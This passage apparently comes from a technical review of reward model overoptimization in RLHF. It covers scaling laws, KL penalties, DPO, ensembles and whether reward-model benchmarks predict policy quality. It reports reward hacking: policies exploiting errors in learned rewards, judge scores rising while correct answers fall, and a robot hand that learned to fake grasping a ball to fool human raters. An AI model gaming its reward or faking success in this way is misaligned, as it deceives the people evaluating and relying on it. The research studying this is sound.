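KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the reward. A model that learns to open every response with a greeting it previously used once in 1,000 responses moves 6.9 nats from its starting policy, about as far as best-of-2,700 sampling, even if greetings have no effect on the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. Even within one method, models at the same KL can differ in how overoptimized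 they are. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a training method that has no penalty for leaving the starting policy. At similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed.

### Curves that rise and then fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the gold reward model's score as language models were optimised against smaller reward models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R was close to

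- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives the following curve.

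| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and its height is α²/(4β) = 1.25. The curve is very flat near the peak, so best-of-100 and best-of-60,000 score almost the same, even though they are well before and well after it.

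Meanwhile the gap between the two rewards keeps growing. Gao and colleagues found that the learned score eventually rises roughly in proportion to d, although they couldn't fit it well. If it rose by 1.2 for each unit of d in this example, the gap would be 0.4 at d = 1 and 1.75 at the peak. So the learned reward can overstate the gains considerably while the true reward is still improving.

Larger reward models had smaller β. Halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles both the height of the peak and its distance d from the start. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, so only β had to change.

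More data also helped, but less predictably, and Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty on KL divergence in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given distance from that point, the penalty raised the learned score but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between them widened. In their experiments, the penalty therefore affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

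Another option is to collect new labels and fit a new reward model partway through training. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of d and has the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold score of β × d × log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, as predicted, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

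### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and their curves have a similar hump. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which inverts the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and treats the penalty strength times the logarithm of a response's density ratio as the reward. It then adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards predict the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula.

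In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. Since they had no gold model, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset and treated the model's win rate as the true score.

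The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

A policy can overoptimize a reward even when it never queries a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this happens because the comparisons contain no information about responses outside the data. Suppose people compared two responses and preferred each equally often, but nobody compared a third. A policy that gives each of the first two half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the third 98%. Training can therefore shift probability to responses that no one has judged.

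### How far can a policy move on a given amount of data?

Gao and colleagues' open question about data now has a partial answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the true reward that any policy can gain from M comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. If the policy stays within K nats of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, then

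average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first half of the proof considers movement alone. A general inequality for KL divergence limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains the √KL rise at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves.

The second half limits how much the policy can gain from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top response among those 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws is on average no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This gives the term with log(1 + 2pM).

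For σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Comparisons (M) | KL beyond which the limit stops rising (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.26 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |

Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the largest possible gain. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of nearly σ√(2 min{K, log(p√M)}) when K and the amount of data are large, even with noisy labels. Together, the two results suggest that ten times as much data allows 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of movement, which means n in best-of-n sampling can grow by a factor of about 3 to 10.

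The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or up to 300,000 comparisons in all. For each reward model, the researchers found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They fitted a + b√(log M) to these peak scores.

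The fits accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results.

These fits strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a straight line in M accounted for only 57% of the variation and √M for 80%, compared with 99.0% for log M and 99.2% for √(log M). The fits are weaker evidence for the square root in √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight-line function of log M, so ten data points can hardly separate the two. The tests did favour the square root for the two larger reward models.

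The experiment also increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so the growth may reflect a wider variety of prompts as much as a larger number of comparisons. None of the test responses appeared in the training data. In the mathematical model, a policy would have no information about them, so a good fit doesn't show that the gains arise in the way the proof assumes.

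The theorem shows how a KL limit should grow with the data, but it can't be used to calculate the limit because p is unknown. It also explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. The proof that the gain is achievable uses a reward equal to the expected true reward given the data. When a policy is trained on this reward, raising its KL limit never lowers true reward on average. Real reward models have errors that don't average out in this way, so true reward can fall as the limit is raised.

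*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a similar model in which true returns fall very far. Unless people provide an enormous amount of information about the true reward, a capable enough agent that maximises the learned reward does worse than one that ignores the learned reward. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, some learned reward based on the same amount of information is useful.

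### Why the true return can turn around

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically, in a way that applies even if the policy never leaves the training data. The paper describes a policy by the (discounted) frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the average return. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest.

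For example, suppose a robot divides a ten-hour day between idling, vacuuming and mopping. The true reward for an hour of each is 0, 1 and 2, but the learned reward is 0, 3 and 2. The robot starts out idling all day, and training changes its schedule in whichever direction raises the learned reward fastest.

| Stage | Idling | Vacuuming | Mopping | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
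| Start | 10 h | 0 h | 0 h | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 0 h | 8 h | 2 h | 28 | 12 |
| End of training | 0 h | 10 h | 0 h | 30 | 10 |

At first, training changes the time spent on each activity in proportion to how far its learned reward is above or below the average of the three. The robot adds four hours of vacuuming for every hour of mopping, so both the learned and true returns rise. Once there is no idle time left, the robot can vacuum more only by mopping less. The learned return still rises, but the true return falls, even though the error in the learned reward has not changed.

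Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the angle between the directions of the two rewards, which is 49 degrees here. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

gain in learned return per unit of movement < sin θ × (the largest possible gain per unit).

For the robot, sin 49° is about 0.76. The first stage gains at the largest possible rate, but the second gains at only 0.33 times that rate, which is below 0.76, so the rule stops training with a true return of 12. The rule is deliberately conservative because it stops when any true reward within the angle might begin to fall. If the learned reward had been exactly right but the designer had allowed for an error of 49 degrees, stopping would have lost 2 of the 30 available points.

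They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, with learned rewards made by blending two random rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't show how often rewards fitted to human data fail. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards, and the designer may not know the true reward. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

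### When a KL penalty fails

A limit on KL divergence can fail completely if the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential rate as the error gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's learned rewards have a heavy upper tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

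A policy can raise its average learned reward by very occasionally giving extreme responses. To raise the average by about 10, it can have a tenth of its responses score above 100, or a hundredth score above 1,000. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy exceeds a score t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

| Score exceeded (t) | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
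|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty falls towards zero. The policy in the last row behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average can barely change, and the learned reward's gain of at least 10 is almost entirely error.

The result doesn't apply if the learned reward is bounded or has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit when the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

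Errors in the learned reward can undo the gains from optimization if they are not independent of the true reward, even if they average zero. In one example, true rewards are normally distributed, and the learned reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for those in between. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest learned scores still come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting ever higher scores therefore brings the average true reward back to that of the starting policy.

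The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score unusually highly. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average learned reward by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect that Gao and colleagues' curves fall because the learned reward's errors depend on the true reward, with the responses it overrates tending to be worse than average. They can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails.

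*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making a response much more frequent. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this keeps the learned reward bounded at a fixed divergence.

### Do ensembles of reward models help?

In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, relearners did better when the reward was the average of five networks, because the networks made different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

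Suppose the five models score a bad response 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and a good response 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3. The bad response has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.8, but the good response has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each average also puts the good response ahead, 2.7 to −1.6.

In best-of-n experiments with a gold model, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization up to n = 12,500 when they used an ensemble's lowest score or its average minus a penalty for disagreement. This held even when they flipped a quarter of the training labels, although the plain average then led to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the two methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final score.

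As with the Feeding reward, an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors average out to zero, the loss from using an ensemble shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only leads to the policy that is optimal for their biased average.

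Shared mistakes do occur in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels instead of a gold model and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. The judges' combined score kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single judge.

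### Can anyone predict the peak?

Researchers can't tell where a true-reward curve will peak while it is still rising. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves, for example, end at 8.4 nats, and true reward could start to fall beyond that. Fitting a formula to the rising part may not help either. Suppose a researcher has measured the earlier curve, R = d(1 − 0.2d), only between 1 and 3.6 nats. The reinforcement learning formula with α = 0.8 and β = 0.28 stays within about 0.02 of that curve over this range, but it peaks at about 41 nats instead of 6.25.

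This problem arises with real data too. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d fitted their win rates about equally well. Even with the right formula, small errors in the coefficients can move the predicted peak a lot. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so with α = 1, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.27 moves the peak from a KL divergence (d²) of 106 nats to 223 nats.

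Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They could also predict peak scores for reward models of different sizes. So these scaling laws can predict a peak when researchers already have gold scores for similar models, prompts and training methods, but a team that has only the learned reward can't fit them.

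*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives an equation for the n at which the true reward peaks, but the equation contains the true reward. For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) suggests looking at the highest-scoring responses in particular. It argues that the relation between the learned and true rewards among these responses determines whether a finite best n exists, and that the overall correlation between the two rewards determines its value.

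Even if the gold peak is predicted accurately, people may start to like the responses less at a different point. If the gold model shares errors with the reward models it tests, the gold score will keep rising while the policy exploits a shared error, and the peak will appear too late. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for the gold model and the smaller reward models, and warned that correlations between reward models might make their results misleading. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises the same concern about its own 32-billion-parameter gold model, which belongs to the same family as the models it judges. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from a different family than the reward models.

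A gold model also can't correct for mistakes in the human labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on those labels would score the fake grasp highly, and its curve would keep rising as the policy got better at faking.

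## Do test scores of a learned reward predict how good the trained policy will be?

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose one by a test score, most often its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments showed that a reward can do very well on such a test and still produce a bad policy. But a developer with ten candidates mainly needs to know whether the ones with higher scores tend to produce better policies. To study this, researchers improve a policy with each of many rewards and correlate the rewards' test scores with the policies' true scores. The published correlations range from almost 0.9 to below zero.

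### Ten reward models that took turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten versions of one preference dataset, flipped a different share of the labels in each, and fitted a reward model to each version. They then optimised a language model against each of the ten. Every reward model served once as the gold model, with the other nine as learned rewards, so ten models gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the learned reward had delivered:

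share of gain = (true score with the learned reward − starting score) / (true score with the gold model − starting score).

If the policy starts at 1 and reaches 3 with the gold model but 2.5 with the learned reward, the share is 0.75.

The accuracies came from RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers optimised the policies by best-of-n sampling and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with the share of gain.

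| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Choosing the most accurate reward model was much better than guessing, but it often missed the one that produced the best policy. When the policies were ranked, the average reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) of the policy from the most accurate reward model was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A random choice among nine policies would average 0.31.

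Reward models with similar accuracy also led to quite different results. One simple theory would rule this out. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, accuracy alone determines what share of a gain in learned reward is real:

real share = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy)).

This value is 0.90 at an accuracy of 90%, 0.50 at 75% and 0.10 at 60%. Wen and colleagues computed the same curve numerically, and some of their best-of-n results were far from it. When they used the reward model with unflipped labels as the true reward, the gold score hardly dropped as n grew. When they instead used a model with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score declined noticeably for nearly every learned reward, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case. They suspect that errors other than simple noise caused the difference.

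These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect. The ten reward models shared a base model and a dataset and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, a difference that accuracy measures well. Reward models from different companies differ in many other ways. The 90 pairs also contain much less information than 90 independent experiments, because they reuse the same ten models.

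### Which comparisons make a good test?

For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results on mathematics prompts better when it was also measured on mathematics prompts. The Spearman correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 when accuracy was measured on chat, coding or safety prompts. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics was 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt may change its responses to another.

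The quality of the responses mattered too. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Scores on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results, while scores on pairs of a top and a middling response best predicted PPO results. They attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that most of its later responses are good and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

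Testing a reward model on responses from the model that developers are going to train did not consistently make its test scores more predictive. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses, 0.68 to 0.70 with those of three other models, and 0.75 with RewardBench's original mixture. For PPO, it was 0.65 with the policy's own responses and 0.61 with the original mixture, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty.

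Going from two to five responses per prompt slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and results, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. One reason is that 1,000 responses make 500 pairs with two per prompt, but 2,000 pairs with five. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But people have to compare the extra responses, and with the number of human comparisons fixed instead, more responses per prompt gave no significant benefit for PPO.

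### A benchmark that predicts best-of-n better than training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more reward models on a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, a reward model scores four responses to each prompt and must score the correct one highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

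For the best-of-n test, the researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The quality of the selected responses, averaged over seven kinds of task such as mathematics and programming, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

The results were different with PPO, where benchmark scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. The researchers trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before this training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a comparable model that learned from preferences through DPO instead of PPO, scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to train weaker policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 generally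 trained policies about as good as the DPO model.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, and these usually came from a different lineage than the policy. A lineage is a series of models in which each is a further-trained version of the last. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams trained them further in different ways. That difference was enough to make the Tulu policy perform poorly when trained with reward models built on Llama Instruct, and changing the KL penalty didn't remove the gap. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO.

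The mismatch seems to matter only during training. The 113 reward models in the best-of-n test came from many lineages and all scored Tulu's responses, yet their benchmark results predicted best-of-n performance well. So a reward model from another lineage can apparently rank the starting policy's responses but still fail as that policy changes. Malik and colleagues recommend training a reward model from one's own base model, using the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

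The PPO results may understate the differences between decent reward models, because the result reported for each model is the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. A policy that peaked and then collapsed could therefore look the same as one that remained good.

### Why an accurate reward can train a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the mathematics of policy gradient methods such as PPO. These methods make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below.

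In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A small training step changes the logit in proportion to

π(y) × (learned reward of y − average learned reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of the response. If all the likely responses have nearly the same learned reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. Unlikely responses can have very different rewards, but their small π(y) makes their effect small too.

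In an invented example, a policy gives four responses equally often and almost never produces gibberish. One learned reward ranks everything correctly but gives the four common responses nearly equal scores. Another reverses the order of two of the common responses.

| Response | True reward | Squeezed reward | Swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 1 | 3.97 | 1 |
| Fair | 2 | 3.98 | 3 |
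| Good | 3 | 3.99 | 2 |
| Excellent | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Pairs in the right order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Variance over the policy's responses | 1.25 | 0.0001 | 1.25 |
| Initial rise in true reward per unit of training | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

Despite its mistake, the swapped reward at first improves the policy 80 times as fast as the other learned reward. Both rewards already run from 0 to 4, so putting them on the same scale wouldn't remove this difference.

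Training could in principle start slowly and then speed up. Razin and colleagues proved that this cannot happen quickly when the variance is low, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. For language models trained with very small steps, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's responses)^(−1/3).

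If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to produce, so a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly the same reward to all the likely responses of another.

They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model as the gold model. They trained five rewards on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and other models, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the five learned rewards, the gold model and its compressed version.

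| Reward | Variance over the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

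Training on the squeezed gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

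The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train a policy, and they measure progress early in training. A reward's variance affects how fast the policy changes, while its accuracy affects whether the policy improves and for how long. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than the one trained on the gold model, and some got worse.

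High variance does not guarantee a good result either. In another experiment, the researchers compared four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training on it raised the learned reward the most. The true reward did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. The model that gave the best true reward varied with the starting policy.

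Best-of-n sampling doesn't have the problem of slow training. It picks the response with the highest reward, and a lead of 0.01 is enough to do that as well as a lead of 1, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### Not every error does harm

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although some have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which mistakes matter under policy gradient training. If a bad response wrongly outscores a better one but still scores below the policy's average, training will usually still make the bad response less common. A wrong score for a very unlikely response also has little effect at first, because the change in a response's logit scales with its probability.

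The proof of the second claim covers a fixed amount of training, and the initial probability at which an error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The claim is therefore consistent with the earlier example of 1,000 responses, in which one rare, overrated response eventually took over.

Some mistakes in the learned reward can even speed up improvement. In one of their examples, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The average reward is then about −0.82. By the formula for logits, the mediocre response gets a push of 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162, and the best gets 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018. The mediocre response's logit therefore grows about 90 times as fast, and the best response becomes rarer. Once nearly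 every response is mediocre, the policy can remain stuck for a very long time. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it.

A related experiment suggests that real language models can get stuck in this way. The researchers trained a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses let it learn both. In other cases, half points worked better.

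Shang and colleagues used the theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which counts a comparison as wrong only if the worse response scores at least as high as both the better response and the policy's average. Suppose the policy's average learned reward is 3, and the reward model gives 1 to the better response and 2 to the worse one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, since training will tend to suppress both responses. Estimating the average requires some sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

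One study trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, chosen to have a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the improvement in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the Spearman correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 for every measure and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely responses didn't consistently help.

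With only 13 reward models, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3 if there is no real relationship, so a small advantage for one measure on one policy is weak evidence that the measure is better. The advantage is more believable because it recurred with other prompts, another gold model and a different way of judging the policies, but all the correlations were weak in those tests too.

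Accuracy on a benchmark for personal preferences had similarly low correlations with policy results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from individual users, each with two responses of high general quality, only one of which suits that user's stated needs. The best reward model was about 76% accurate. Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six reward models to improve a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on their benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for accuracy on two earlier sets of personal preferences.

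Six reward models are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the ranking of the six were random, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers point out that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand comparisons per subject area, which makes each accuracy more certain but doesn't add reward models. The new benchmark also had an advantage over the earlier ones, because the policies answered its questions and a language model judged them by the same user needs.

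In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts that general benchmarks for reward models are useful. What counts as a good response, including when to refuse a request, depends on the application and the organisation's policies, so reward models for different applications aren't really comparable.

### Robots need tests that include failures

Many robot rewards use video and a written instruction to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of a task the robot has completed. A common test is value-order correlation. For each video of a successful run, researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted progress at each frame and the frame's position in time. If the prediction rises steadily from start to finish, the correlation is 1.

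In successful videos, later frames nearly always show more progress, so the test can't distinguish a reward that measures progress from one that measures elapsed time. A reward based only on elapsed time would get a perfect score, but it would also give the maximum reward to a robot that dropped a cup halfway through and waved its arm until time ran out. The Feeding reward relied on a similar shortcut, which worked only while the spoon was in front of the mouth.

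*Robometer* trains several versions of its reward model and tests them on unfamiliar scenes, some with unfamiliar robots. It measures value-order correlation and how well each version ranks failed, partly successful and fully successful runs of the same task.

| Training data | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau for ordering runs | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
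| Progress labels from successful runs | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model got much better at telling good runs from bad ones, but its value-order correlation barely changed. The added comparisons included videos of the wrong task and videos with a section played backwards, so they gave the model some examples of lost progress even without real failures.

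Value-order correlation can also be higher for the worse reward. On a separate dataset of robot failures and corrections, a general vision-language model fine-tuned on similar data had a value-order correlation of 0.73 and a tau of 0.10. Robometer, without fine-tuning on that data, had a lower correlation of 0.65 but a higher tau of 0.44.

A test set that includes failed runs can still miss a reward model's weakness if the failures are too similar. Lee and colleagues trained their RoboReward models to score a finished run from 1 to 5. Most of the available recordings showed successes, so they created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting the videos short. Training without these artificial failures raised the average error on the full benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450 points. On the part of the benchmark with natural failures by one type of robot, the error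 hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without), because the training data still included natural failures from that robot.

### Do better robot scores lead to better robots?

In simulations, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy and the trained policy's success. They also trained a physical robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person's judgements of success, their RoboReward 8B model, or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. RoboReward 8B had an average benchmark error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

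| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model trained the better policy on both tasks. *Robometer* reports a similar result. Robometer ordered runs better than the smaller RoboReward 4B, with a tau of 0.64 against 0.50. When used for training on a real robot, it raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

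These comparisons agree with the benchmarks, but each involves only two learned rewards that differ considerably in quality, so they are weak evidence about whether a small improvement in a test score would lead to a better policy.

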